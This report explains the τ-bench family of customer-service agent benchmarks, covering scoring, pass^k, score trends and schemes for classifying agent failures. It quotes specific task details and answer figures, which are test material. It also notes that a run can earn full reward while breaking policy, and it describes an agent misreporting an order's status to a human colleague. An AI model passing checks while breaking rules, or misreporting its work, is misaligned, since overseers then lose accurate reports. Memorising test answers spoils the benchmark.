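# How customer-service agents fail in benchmarks with written policies: error categories and their frequencies

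## How the benchmarks work and what they count as a failure

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") is a family of benchmarks for language-model agents that work in customer service. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, launched the first version in June 2024, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement. In each test an agent talks with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop, a phone company or a bank. The agent has tools that read and change a database, and it has a domain policy: the written rules and procedures for the job, such as who may cancel a booking.

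Agents fail many of these tests, and researchers have sorted the failures into categories, such as refunding the wrong card, making a cancellation that the policy forbids, or never getting to a second request. The reported share of failures in each category varies widely, partly because agents have changed a great deal since 2024 and partly because benchmarks define failure differently and researchers count it differently.

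### One retail task from start to finish

In one retail task, a separate language model, the user simulator, plays a customer named Mei Davis from an instruction that the agent never sees. Mei wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. She makes both requests together. If she can have only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also gives her postcode and says she is in debt, sad and brief.

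The agent starts with the domain policy in its prompt and a set of tools. Some tools perform read actions, which only look something up, such as the contents of an order or the price of a product variant, and others perform write actions, which change the database, such as a return or an exchange. The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, and to describe each write action and get an explicit "yes" before taking it. It allows returns and exchanges only for an order with the status "delivered", and either action changes that status. Mei's three items belong to one order, so she can have the return or the exchange but not both.

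In a correct run, the agent finds Mei's account, reads the order and looks up the variants of the bed and the chair. It calculates that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. It explains that she must choose between them, quotes both amounts and gets her agreement. Then it calls the return tool with the order number, the item number of the bottle and a payment method for the refund. The full record of the run, with every message, tool call and tool result, is called the trajectory.

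The task's reference outcome, fixed in advance, is one return in the database and the two amounts somewhere in the agent's messages. Mei's preferences are exact so that only one ending is correct. If the simulator were not instructed to take the larger saving, an exchange would be as defensible as a return.

### The reward and pass^k

The original benchmark gives each run a reward of 1 or 0:

r = r_action × r_output

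The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the author's reference actions produce, and 0 otherwise. The sequence of lookups and the wording of the conversation do not affect it. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain all the required information, in Mei's case the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The rule multiplies the two factors, so a run scores 1 only if both are 1. An agent scores 0 if it returns the bottle but never mentions the $41.64, or if it quotes both amounts correctly but sends the refund to the wrong payment method.

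There is no partial credit. An agent that handles four of five requests gets the same 0 as an agent that does nothing, so somebody has to examine the trajectory to learn what went wrong. The scoring rule also ignores most of the path to the final state, so an agent can get a full reward despite violating the policy, for example by making a return without asking for a "yes".

Language models do not behave identically each time, and the simulated customer phrases things differently from run to run. The benchmark therefore repeats each task and reports pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k independent runs. For a task with n runs and c successes, the estimate is

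pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark then averages this over all tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in three runs out of four. Then pass^1 is 3/4, or 0.75. Four runs contain six possible pairs, and in three of those pairs both runs succeeded, so pass^2 is 0.5. No set of four successes exists, so pass^4 is 0. Coding benchmarks often report the more forgiving pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. On the same record pass@2 would be 1, because every pair contains a success. A shop that must serve every customer properly has more reason to care about pass^k.

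### Four domains and three versions

The 2024 version had two domains, retail and airline. The airline policy depends more on conditions that the agent must check for itself. In one airline task, a customer wants to change a flight's destination from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The policy does not allow changes to basic economy tickets like this one, but it does allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the customer booked 21 hours ago. The agent should therefore cancel the ticket and book a new one. An agent that changes the flight directly or refuses to do anything has made a wrong decision, meaning it chose the wrong kind of action because it missed or misapplied a rule.

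*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain built around dual control, a setting in which the customer has tools too. The simulated customer has a mock phone with 30 functions, 15 for reading information and 15 for making changes. The agent can enable roaming on the account but cannot operate the phone, so it must talk the customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode or checking the status bar.

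Barres and colleagues used a program to generate the telecom tasks by combining small building blocks. Each block has a function that creates a fault (turning airplane mode on), one that repairs it (turning airplane mode off) and one that tests the result (checking whether the phone is connected). The combinations produced 2,285 tasks, from which they drew a balanced set of 114. The program confirms that each task's repairs solve it and that the problem remains until the last repair. Some simulated customers also have a persona, either comfortable with technology or bad at it.

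Barres and colleagues grade telecom runs only with status checks, which test whether certain conditions hold at the end, such as mobile data working. In retail and airline, the whole database must match the expected final state, so one unnecessary write action is enough to fail a run. A telecom agent can change something that no status check covers and still pass. Telecom failures should therefore contain fewer superfluous actions, even if agents take them equally often in all three domains.

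The third version, τ³-bench, came out on 18 March 2026, according to Barres's website. It corrected tasks in the older domains, where outside audits had found errors, and added a banking domain and a voice version. The banking policy is a collection of 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens, that the agent has to search. Some tools appear only in those documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports an average of 18.6 relevant documents and 9.5 tool calls per task, with a maximum of 33. The voice version runs the tasks from the three older domains as live phone calls, with accents, background noise and a caller who interrupts.

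| Domain | Added | Tasks | Agent's tools | Customer has tools | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 2024 | 115 | 7 write, 6 read | No | Final database and required information |
| Airline | 2024 | 50 | 6 write, 6 read | No | Final database and required information |
| Telecom | 2025 | 114 | 6 write, 7 read | Yes | Status checks |
| Banking | 2026 | 97 | Partly hidden in the documents | Yes | Final database or required actions |

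The table gives the older domains as Barres and colleagues described them in 2025, and the details have changed since. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* listing has 375 tasks across the four domains. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* documentation reports more than 75 task fixes and places 97 of the tasks in banking, which leaves 278 for the older three domains, one fewer than in the table. Banking was itself revised within months, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, moved to version 1.0.1 of it in August.

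Implementations of the same benchmark also differ. Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation code from the UK's AI Security Institute, has its own version, *Tau2*. Its airline tasks include goals in plain language, and a grading model decides whether the agent met them. According to its description, telecom tasks require correct tool calls as well as the right end state. With GPT-5 as the agent, Inspect Evals got 58.0% in airline, against 62.5% on the public leaderboard. The standard error on the lower figure is about 7 points, so the gap may be chance. Inspect Evals also ran each task once with no cap on the number of messages, while the leaderboard result comes from four runs per task with a cap. The same trajectory could pass in one implementation and fail in another, so results for single runs can differ more than these averages suggest.

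### Where scores stand in late 2026

The older text domains are nearly saturated. Sierra reports that leading models routinely score above 80% on them at pass^1. In telecom, the highest score Barres and colleagues highlighted in 2025 was 49%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page, a third-party collection of scores, now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. For retail, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* page, also a third-party collection, ranked the same model first at 91.9% in August 2026. Both sites republish scores from other sources, possibly from different set-ups, so the decimals deserve little weight.

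Airline scores are lower. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project, measures them independently by running the agents itself. Its *TAU-bench Airline* table covers the 50 original tasks and models up to August 2025, and no agent in it scored above 56%. HAL has since made a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% on this set, according to HAL's page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and another agent reached 83.1% in the table *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The rise from 56% reflects both better models and better tasks, and these figures do not show how much each contributed.

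Agents still fail most banking tasks. When Sierra released these tasks in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% at pass^1 and 9.3% at pass^4. In a later update from Sierra, GPT-5.5 led with 37.4% and 20.6%. If every task had the same 37.4% chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row would be 0.374 to the fourth power, or about 2%, which is a tenth of the actual figure. GPT-5.5 must therefore solve some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so a breakdown that pools all its failed runs will count the same few difficulties repeatedly.

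Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score by a voice agent rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Text agents that reason before they answer score about 85% on the same tasks.

Less evidence is available for the newest models, partly because the field has begun moving to other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 contains long tables of results but no τ-bench score. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced telecom with banking in its index of model ability in June, to separate the leading models better, then replaced banking with a test of business workflows in September. Sierra's 37.4% comes from a model that OpenAI has since superseded, so it is safest to treat that score as a lower bound on what the best agents can now do.

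Older breakdowns of failures are less informative now that scores have risen this much. An agent that scores 49% fails about 58 of the 114 telecom tasks, while one that scores 99.3% fails fewer than one. Most of the failures that researchers sorted in 2024 and 2025 no longer occur with leading models, and the remaining ones may not divide up in the same proportions. Suppose 20 of an agent's 60 failures are partial resolutions, where it handles some of the customer's requests and leaves others undone. If a later model has 10 failures and 5 are of this kind, the share has risen from a third to a half even though the number has fallen by three quarters. Faulty tasks also make up a larger share of failures as agents improve, because a better agent cannot fix a wrong answer key. HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline domain lists 24 of its 50 tasks as having known issues.

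### Three choices behind every breakdown

A run of the Mei Davis task could fail as follows. The agent overlooks the rule that she can have either the return or the exchange, but not both. It immediately exchanges the bed and the chair, choosing a chair that is not the cheapest. It then tries to return the bottle, but the tool rejects the request because the order's status is no longer "delivered". The agent apologises and ends the conversation without giving her the two amounts. The reward is 0, which does not identify the kind of failure.

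A researcher must first decide whether to count failed runs or individual errors. This is one failed run, but it contains at least four errors: a missed rule, a wrong chair, a request left undone and two amounts never mentioned. Counting errors gives long, messy conversations more weight than short ones. It can also include mistakes that the agent later corrected and mistakes from runs that passed.

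The number of labels allowed per run can also have a large effect on the shares. The wrong chair is a wrong argument, meaning the right kind of tool call for an exchange but with an incorrect value. The exchange itself was a wrong decision, and the unreturned bottle makes the run a partial resolution. If the scheme allows only one label per run, the researcher has to choose among these. Suppose that of 100 failed runs, 20 contain only a wrong argument, 10 only a wrong decision, 40 both of these, and 30 only a partial resolution. The same trajectories then give three different figures for wrong arguments. If each run can have several labels, wrong arguments appear in 60% of failed runs and make up 43% of all labels. If each run gets one label and the researcher prefers "wrong decision" whenever both apply, wrong arguments account for 20% of failed runs.

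The last choice is which error to label when one leads to another. The label can go to the first error, which in Mei's case is the missed rule, or to the decisive error, without which the run would have succeeded. In Mei's case the decisive error is arguably the exchange, since the agent could still have recovered until it made that call. First-error labels tend to fall on misreadings and skipped lookups early in the conversation, while decisive-error labels tend to fall on write actions. First errors are easier to agree on, because calling an error decisive requires a reader to judge how the conversation would have gone without it, which the trajectory doesn't show.

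*SABER* (2025) provides some statistical support for looking at write actions. It compares the actions in τ-bench runs with the expected ones and fits a regression to predict success for three models. Each additional deviation in the number of write actions cut the odds of success by 55 to 92% in airline and by 87 to 96% in retail. For example, an agent with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1, and a 90% cut lowers those odds to 0.4 to 1, a chance of about 29%.

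Much of this follows from the reward rule, though. The rule compares databases, and only write actions change the database, so a run with an extra or missing write action will nearly always fail to earn the reward. The regression identifies the step at which a run is lost but not why the agent took that step. The reason may be that the agent missed a rule or failed to look up a price several turns earlier.

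## Failures sorted by people reading transcripts

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gave the first breakdown based on reading trajectories, and other researchers have since read sets of runs. A reader can notice things that a comparison of databases misses, such as a customer who asks for the wrong lamp. But reading is slow, so the sets are small, and the reader often has to choose between several plausible labels.

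### The first breakdown

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4o, the best-scoring model in their tests, once on each of the 115 retail tasks, and it failed 40. They traced four of these failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, which they then corrected, and sorted the other 36 by hand, giving each run one label. Their text groups wrong arguments with wrong information, which together account for 55% of the failures, but a chart in the 2025 conference version separates the two. The run counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the intervals from those counts.

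| Label | What the agent did | Runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument | Made the right kind of tool call with an incorrect value | 12 | 33% | 20–50% |
| Wrong information | Told the customer something false, or left out something the customer needed | 8 | 22% | 12–38% |
| Wrong decision | Made the wrong kind of tool call because it missed a rule | 9 | 25% | 14–41% |
| Partial resolution | Handled some requests and left others undone | 7 | 19% | 10–35% |

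The shares above exclude the four faulty tasks. When those are included, wrong arguments and wrong information account for 50% of the 40 failures, wrong decisions for 22.5%, partial resolutions for 17.5% and faulty tasks for 10%.

Wrong information covers three mistakes. The agent may omit something the customer asked for, such as a tracking number. It may miscalculate, for example by giving the wrong total price. Or it may state a false fact that leads the customer to change the request. A customer who hears the wrong price, for instance, may cancel an order they would otherwise have kept. The database then ends up wrong even though every tool call did what the customer asked.

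Yao and colleagues separate these errors from wrong decisions by whether a reader needs the domain policy to recognise the mistake. A reader can tell that a lamp is too bright from the customer's request alone, but needs the retail policy to see that exchanging one item used up the order's only exchange. The 25% may understate how often agents break rules, because a missed rule can also lead to a wrong value in an otherwise correct call.

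For partial resolution, Yao and colleagues also chart the success rates of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fall as the number of write actions a task requires rises from zero to four. This decline does not establish that agents forget requests, because wrong arguments alone could produce it. An agent that never forgets a request but handles each one correctly 80% of the time would complete a task with four requests in only 41% of runs (0.8 to the fourth power). Yao and colleagues also stopped every run after 30 agent actions, which could leave the last request of a long task undone, and they do not report how often this happened.

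### Transcripts that fit more than one label

The paper includes one full transcript each of a wrong decision, a wrong argument and a partial resolution. Yao and colleagues say they did not cherry-pick these tasks. In each transcript, a careful reader could defend a different label from the one the paper gives.

In the wrong-decision example, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same delivered order, and he is instructed to have everything addressed in one go. He opens by asking about "a couple of exchanges", but when the agent asks for details, he describes only the keyboard. The agent finds a suitable model, gets his "yes" and calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone. Yusuf then brings up the thermostat, but the first exchange has changed the order's status, so the tool rejects the second. The agent transfers him to a human and insists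 in its note that the order is still "delivered".

Under the retail policy, the agent can call the exchange tool only once and must first remind the customer to list every item. The agent missed this rule by giving no reminder. Yao and colleagues describe a wrong decision as the wrong type of tool call, but the exchange tool was the right one, so the failure doesn't fit that category. The agent listed one item where the reference outcome has two, which fits a wrong argument. It also handled one request and left the other undone, which fits partial resolution. The note to the human colleague contains a further error, since the result of the first exchange had already shown the agent the new status.

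In the wrong-argument example, Mei Kovacs has a desk lamp of medium brightness and wants a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent looks up the shop's 12 variants and offers two with AC adapters as matches, a black lamp of medium brightness and a silver one of low brightness. Only the silver lamp is less bright than her own, but she chooses the black one, confirms, and gets it.

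Yao and colleagues describe this as a failure to reason over a complex inventory and find the one correct lamp. In the transcript, however, the agent finds the correct lamp but mistakenly offers an unsuitable one as well, and the value in its final tool call is exactly what the customer requested. This is closer to wrong information, a category that includes false statements that change what the customer does. A reader could also blame the user simulator, which was instructed to ask for a less bright lamp but picked one as bright as the old lamp, even though the agent had listed the brightness of both.

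In the lamp run, Mei had also asked to exchange a water bottle, and before she committed to the lamp, the agent warned her that it could exchange items from the order only once. The same model, GPT-4o, missed this rule in Yusuf's run, so the "wrong decision" there does not show that it was unable to understand the rule. The difference may be that Mei named both items in her first message while Yusuf held the second one back, but two runs are not enough to tell.

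In the partial-resolution example, Mei Patel has given her house number as 443 instead of 445, and the mistake appears in her profile and both of her orders. Her instruction is to check the address, correct it everywhere if necessary, and then swap a jigsaw for an easier one. The agent completes three of the four write actions in the reference outcome and leaves one order with the wrong address.

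According to the paper's main text, the agent stopped after checking only one order, but the transcript shows that it opened both orders and that both had the wrong address. It then told Mei only about the order with the jigsaw. Mei asked it to correct "my user address and the order address" and never asked about the second order, so the agent did everything she explicitly asked for. Its failure to mention the second wrong address could count as wrong information. The run could also count as a fault of the user simulator, which reduced "all order addresses" to one.

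*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench runs to see which policy rules agents struggle with. In one airline run from the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 misses a rule and records a wrong value as a result. The customer, Sofia Kim, is a silver member with an economy ticket who wants an earlier return flight and a second checked bag. The agent finds her booking, rejects the fastest connection because one leg has no economy seats left, and works out which of her gift cards can cover the cost. Then it records the new bag as one she must pay for. The policy gives silver members in economy two free bags, so the number of paid bags should have been 0 rather than 1.

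The agent used the right tool with one incorrect value, so the error counts as a wrong argument. But it also meets Yao and colleagues' test for a wrong decision, because a reader cannot recognise it without the baggage rules. The agent had also quoted a $50 fee for the bag several messages earlier, so a reader who labels the first error could choose wrong information. Liu and colleagues offer the run as an illustration and do not estimate how common such errors are. If some of the 12 wrong arguments from 2024 were of this kind, GPT-4o missed a rule more often than the 25% for wrong decisions suggests.

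### How often readers blame the customer

The simulated customer contributed to the failure in all three retail transcripts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this in the keyboard and lamp cases, but argue that the agent has to cope because real customers also do not know the shop's policy and vary in how carefully they check things. On this view, a run counts as the agent's failure whenever a better agent could have succeeded.

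In the conference version, Yao and colleagues also counted who was to blame for failures in the airline domain. They tried four ways of simulating the customer: having a language model reply directly, or adding a reasoning step, a check by a second model, or repeated revision. For each method, they read 50 randomly chosen failures by GPT-4o. They blamed the customer for 2% of the failures with the first two methods and 4% with the other two, or one or two of the 50. They blamed the agent for between 88% and 98%, and something else for the rest.

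A rate of one run in 50 has a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10%, so the samples are too small to rank the four methods. The low figures also depend on how the reader assigns blame. A customer who asks for a flight that contradicts its own instruction is clearly at fault, but one who mentions items one at a time, as Yusuf did, is at fault only if the reader expects the simulator to follow the spirit of its instruction. Readers with this stricter expectation would probably blame the customer more often than Yao and colleagues did.

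### Calls with invented identifiers

Some errors require much less judgement to count. Yao and colleagues counted tool calls that contained a nonexistent user, product, order or item ID. GPT-4o made 0.46 of these calls per retail task, or about 53 over the 115 tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 2.08 per task when it used function calling, its developer's built-in format for tool calls. It made 6.34 per task as an "Act" agent, which writes each action as ordinary text without reasoning first.

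The last two figures come from the same model, so the change of format alone tripled the number of invented IDs. The Act agent invented nearly 14 times as many IDs as GPT-4o, but the two differ in both model and format. When both models use function calling, the gap is about 4.5-fold.

These counts cannot be converted into a share of failed runs, because an agent can recover from some errors. For example, a tool that receives a non-existent order number returns an error and leaves the database unchanged, and the agent can then look up the correct number. The counts are more useful for comparing weak agents with strong ones than for explaining the 36 failures.

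### What a sample of 36 can support

Nine wrong decisions in 36 failures is 25%, but another pass over the same tasks would produce a different set of failures. A 95% interval gives a range of underlying shares that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. For small samples, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Missed rules accounted for 25% of the 36 failures. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for their share is 14% to 41%.

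The interval for wrong arguments, 20% to 50%, overlaps most of this range, so it is unclear from the data which of the two was more common. Wrong arguments and wrong information together accounted for 20 of the 36 runs, with an interval of 40% to 70%, so they may or may not have made up most of GPT-4o's retail failures.

These intervals account only for chance in which failures occurred and assume that every label is right. Relabeling one run changes a category's share by 2.8 percentage points. If a second reader moved two of the 12 wrong arguments to wrong decisions, wrong decisions would become the largest category, by 11 runs to 10. Such changes seem easy to justify from the transcripts. Yao and colleagues report neither a second reader nor a rate of agreement. They also tested rule-following by removing the policy from the prompt, but that experiment measures success rates and does not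 check the labels.

The breakdown covers only one 2024 model, GPT-4o, in one domain. Each of the four kinds of failure occurred at least seven times, and none accounted for nearly all the failures.

### Labelling the first unrecoverable error

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled failures with a more explicit procedure. Their dataset contains 115 failed runs from three domains. A quarter of them (29) are customer-service conversations from τ-bench retail. The rest are 42 runs from Flash, a system that diagnoses recurring incidents in live computer services, and 44 from Magentic-One, a team of agents that works with websites and files.

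As in the 2024 retail runs, Barke and colleagues used GPT-4o and started from 115 runs, one per task. Of these, 29 failed, compared with 40 in the earlier set, a difference that chance alone could produce.

The annotators first marked every point at which the agent stopped making progress towards a correct outcome, including errors that it later repaired. They wrote a short description of each one and grouped similar descriptions into categories, revising the list until new runs no longer required new categories. Then they worked backwards from the end of each run to the earliest error from which the agent never recovered. This error determined the run's label. A retail run took them 20 minutes on average.

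The procedure led to nine root causes. The counts for the retail runs again follow from the published percentages.

| Root cause | Meaning | Retail runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-specified intent | The agent lacked information that it needed at that point | 8 | 27.6% |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent reasoned wrongly about what a tool returned | 7 | 24.1% |
| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstood the customer's goal or constraints | 7 | 24.1% |
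| Instruction adherence | The agent skipped a required step, took an unplanned one or broke a policy rule | 3 | 10.3% |
| Intent not supported | No tool existed for the requested action | 2 | 6.9% |
| Invalid invocation | The tool call had missing or malformed values | 1 | 3.4% |
| System failure | A tool was unreachable | 1 | 3.4% |
| Invention of information | The agent made up, altered or omitted information | 0 | 0% |
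| Guardrails triggered | A safety or access restriction blocked the agent | 0 | 0% |

The largest category has no counterpart in the 2024 breakdown. Yusuf's run might belong in this category, because he had named only one item when the agent made the exchange. It might equally belong under instruction adherence, because the policy told the agent to ask for the full list. The choice affects whether the problem appears to lie with the customer or the agent.

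Instruction adherence, the category that explicitly covers policy violations, accounts for 3 of the 29 retail runs, compared with 9 wrong decisions out of 36 in 2024. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o had become better at following rules, because the interval for 3 in 29 (4% to 26%) overlaps the earlier one. An annotator could also have put a missed rule in another category, such as intent–plan misalignment if the agent made a plan that the policy did not allow.

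Focusing on unrecoverable errors also hides some kinds of failure. GPT-4o made many calls with invented IDs in 2024, yet invention of information is at zero here. An agent can usually recover from a rejected ID, so that error will seldom determine a run's label. Partial resolution is also no longer a category. In Mei Patel's run, no tool call prevented the agent from correcting the second address at any time before she ended the conversation. An annotator who needs a single decisive step would have to pick an earlier message, perhaps the one in which the agent treated her request as about one order. The label would then be intent–plan misalignment.

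The choice between the first error and the unrecoverable error may matter less in retail than elsewhere. The annotators marked only 39 errors in the 29 retail runs. Every run has at least one, so at least 19 have exactly one, and in those the two errors are the same. The 44 Magentic-One runs contain 295 errors, or 6.7 per run. A share pooled across all 115 runs would be a poor guide to customer service, because the other two domains also have a different mix of causes. Misinterpretation of tool output accounts for about a third of failures in both, and under-specified intent accounts for 19% in Flash and none in Magentic-One.

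### How far the labels can be reproduced

Barke and colleagues describe extensive discussion among the annotators but don't report how often two of them independently chose the same label. They do provide an indirect comparison with another research team, because the Magentic-One runs come from an earlier dataset, Who&When, that already had a label for the failed step. The two sets of labels agree on that step in only 16 of the 44 runs. In one disagreement, the Who&When label marks an early failure to open some documents. Barke and colleagues point out that the agent got past this by switching tools, and they place the decisive error later, where it made up a file path. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from different definitions of the failed step. These runs are also longer and more complicated than retail conversations, so agreement in retail could well be higher.

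GPT-5 was also tested on whether it could reproduce the human annotators' labels, given the category definitions and the same procedure. On the retail runs, it chose the same category as the annotators did 25% of the time and exactly the same step 32% of the time. Always answering "under-specified intent" would have matched 28% of the categories.

The AgentRx system turns the policy, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far into checks, and also gives the model a list of the checks that failed. One such check is whether the number of T-shirts the agent reported matches the number the tool returned. With the best set-up in the main comparison, agreement rose to 40% for the category and 54% for the step. In another test, adding made-up examples raised category agreement to 46%. The model was much better at finding roughly where an error occurred than at naming its category, and came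 within five steps of the human choice in 84% of runs, in conversations with a median length of 36 steps.

Low agreement could mean that GPT-5 labeled the transcripts poorly, or that the categories overlap and competent readers would disagree too. A second set of human labels for the same 29 runs would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone produces one, differences of a few percentage points between the retail categories are not meaningful.

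### Eleven telecom failures

A more recent paper, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), tests a way to stop an agent's early misunderstandings from influencing its later replies. This can help only if agents often fail for that reason, so one of the researchers read GPT-5-mini's 11 failures from a single pass over 20 τ²-bench telecom tasks.

In four of the runs, the agent never tried the right fix. In another four, it had the right approach but ran out of turns, a category that also covers difficult customer personas. Of the other three, one failed because the agent got stuck in a loop, one because it transferred the customer to a human too early, and one because the simulated customer stopped after the first message. Only the loop looked like the problem the method was meant to solve.

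The researcher used no rubric and nobody else checked the labels, so the paper presents the breakdown as a hypothesis rather than a measured classification. Four failures in 11 is 36%, with an interval of 15% to 65%. GPT-5-mini solved 45%, 55% and 60% of the 20 tasks in three passes, and the 11 failures appear to come from the lowest-scoring pass. The other two passes had nine and eight failures, which might have divided differently among the categories.

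None of the five categories covers wrong arguments in tool calls, and a telecom agent has fewer chances to choose the wrong product or refund the wrong card. None directly measures missed rules either, though transferring a customer too early may break one. Some categories also depend on the test's settings. If a higher turn limit had allowed all four runs that ran out of time to succeed, the share of failures labeled "never tries the right fix" would have risen from 36% (4 of 11) to 57% (4 of 7), even though the agent was making the same mistakes.

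## Failures sorted by language-model judges

Barke and colleagues' annotators spent about 20 minutes on each retail run. At that pace, reading 7,000 runs would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Researchers who want error shares for many models, domains or languages therefore use a model judge, a language model that reads each run and assigns error labels.

With thousands of runs, chance variation almost disappears. The 95% interval around a share of 25% is 27 points wide with 36 failures and about 2 points wide with 7,000. But a larger sample does not correct a judge's systematic errors, such as a tendency to label omissions as rule violations.

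### What a judge reads and returns

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customers with emotions such as frustration, anxiety or excitement, and used a language-model judge to sort the failed runs. For each run, the judge gets the domain policy, the customer's hidden instruction, the guidelines for the user simulator, the reference sequence of actions, and the full conversation with every tool call and result. It returns a list of errors, each with the responsible side (agent or user), the severity, one or more fault labels, the turn where the error occurred and a short justification. One run can therefore produce many labels.

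### Two labelling schemes

The code that Yao and colleagues released with τ-bench includes a simple judge for failed runs. It first assigns fault to the user, the agent or the environment (the tools and the database). If the agent is found at fault, the judge then picks a fault type, such as a wrong tool, a wrong argument or a partly completed goal. These types resemble three of the four labels from the 2024 breakdown, but none mentions the domain policy.

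The conversation review in τ²-bench is more detailed. For every error, the judge records the responsible party, the turn, a severity level and one or more tags. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions from the judge's prompt, and the table below paraphrases them.

| Tag | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Missed required action | An expected and necessary action did not happen |
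| Guideline violation | A message or action conflicts with the guidelines or policy |
| Wrong sequence | Actions came in the wrong order |
| Premature termination | One side ended the conversation or accepted an incomplete result while the other was still making progress |
| Incorrect interpretation | A misreading of a message or a tool result |
| Hallucination | Invented information |
| Inconsistent behaviour | A statement or action contradicts an earlier one |
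| Tool call argument error | A well-formed call with incorrect values |
| Tool call schema error | A tool name that does not exist, a missing argument or the wrong type of value |
| Irrelevant tool call | A call with no bearing on the task |
| Revealed info early | Information shared too soon, for example before verification |
| Interruption error | A badly timed interruption, or a missing one (voice version only) |
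| Other | Anything that fits no other tag |

An agent error is critical if it directly caused the task to fail, or if it violated an important security or policy requirement, even in a run that succeeded. Otherwise it is minor. The judge sorts the simulated customer's errors into critical errors that helped the agent, critical errors that hindered it, and minor errors. It also checks every factual detail the customer gives and counts any that it cannot derive from the instruction as a hallucination.

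The two schemes give different accounts of Yusuf Rossi's run, in which the agent exchanged only a keyboard and so lost the chance to exchange a thermostat from the same order. Under the older classifier, the result depends first on whom the judge blames. If the judge blames Yusuf for mentioning only one item, the breakdown omits the agent's failure to ask for the full list. If the judge blames the agent, it must classify the error as either a wrong argument, because the call listed one item instead of two, or a partly completed goal.

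With the τ² review, a judge could reasonably return four errors:

| Error | Responsible | Tags | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not remind Yusuf to list every item | Agent | Missed required action; guideline violation | Critical |
| The agent exchanges only the keyboard | Agent | Tool call argument error | Critical |
| The agent tells a human colleague that the order is still "delivered" | Agent | Incorrect interpretation | Minor |
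| Yusuf describes one item, although his instruction is to have everything addressed in one go | User | Guideline violation | Critical, hindered the agent |

Guideline violations would then be one of the agent's four tags, or 25%. Another judge might understand the conversation just as correctly but merge the first two errors and tag them only as a missed required action, which would reduce the share of guideline violations to zero.

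### GPT-5-mini's errors in English

Nguyen and colleagues translated τ²-bench into Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese to test how well agents work in languages other than English. They ran GPT-5-mini three times on each of 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, simulating the customer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then reviewed all the runs, including the successful ones.

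The table below shows the agent's critical and minor errors combined, by tag, in the English version of two domains. The shares are calculated from the published counts.

| Tag | Airline (150 runs) | Share | Retail (342 runs) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline violation | 120 | 35% | 144 | 32% |
| Missed required action | 87 | 25% | 128 | 28% |
| Incorrect interpretation | 58 | 17% | 73 | 16% |
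| Premature termination | 29 | 8% | 15 | 3% |
| Hallucination | 13 | 4% | 18 | 4% |
| Wrong sequence | 12 | 4% | 27 | 6% |
| Inconsistent behaviour | 12 | 4% | 25 | 6% |
| Tool call argument error | 9 | 3% | 13 | 3% |
| All others | 2 | 1% | 10 | 2% |

Wrong arguments were the largest group in the 2024 retail breakdown, at 33%, but they are only 3% here. GPT-5-mini is much newer than GPT-4o and may well fill in tool calls more accurately. The labels also work differently: Yao and colleagues had to give each failed run one label, and "wrong argument" fits a run that ends with the wrong item in the database, whereas the τ² judge can instead tag the misreading or broken rule that led to the wrong item. These counts don't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the labels.

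Counting only critical errors also changes the ranking in retail. The judge labeled 100 of the 120 guideline violations in airline tasks critical, but only 70 of the 144 in retail tasks. Among critical errors in retail, missed required actions outnumber guideline violations 75 to 70.

Even a critical tag does not mean that the error made the run fail. GPT-5-mini failed about 46 of the 150 English airline runs, but the judge found a critical agent error in 81 runs, so at least 35 of those 81 passed.

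### What changes in other languages

Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of translation. The first translated only the conversation, the second only the tool descriptions, and the third the conversation, tools, policy and database.

Missed required actions, guideline violations and incorrect interpretations were the three most common tags in every setting, at roughly 3 to 6 per 100 agent turns. The next most common tags occurred about 0.7 to 1.2 times per 100 turns, and the rest fewer than 0.2 times. With everything translated, the two most common tags reached 6.3 and 6.2 per 100 turns, about 1.3 times their English rates. Argument errors rose to 2.8 times their English rate and schema errors to 3.8 times, but both remained less common, at 0.91 and 0.12 per 100 turns.

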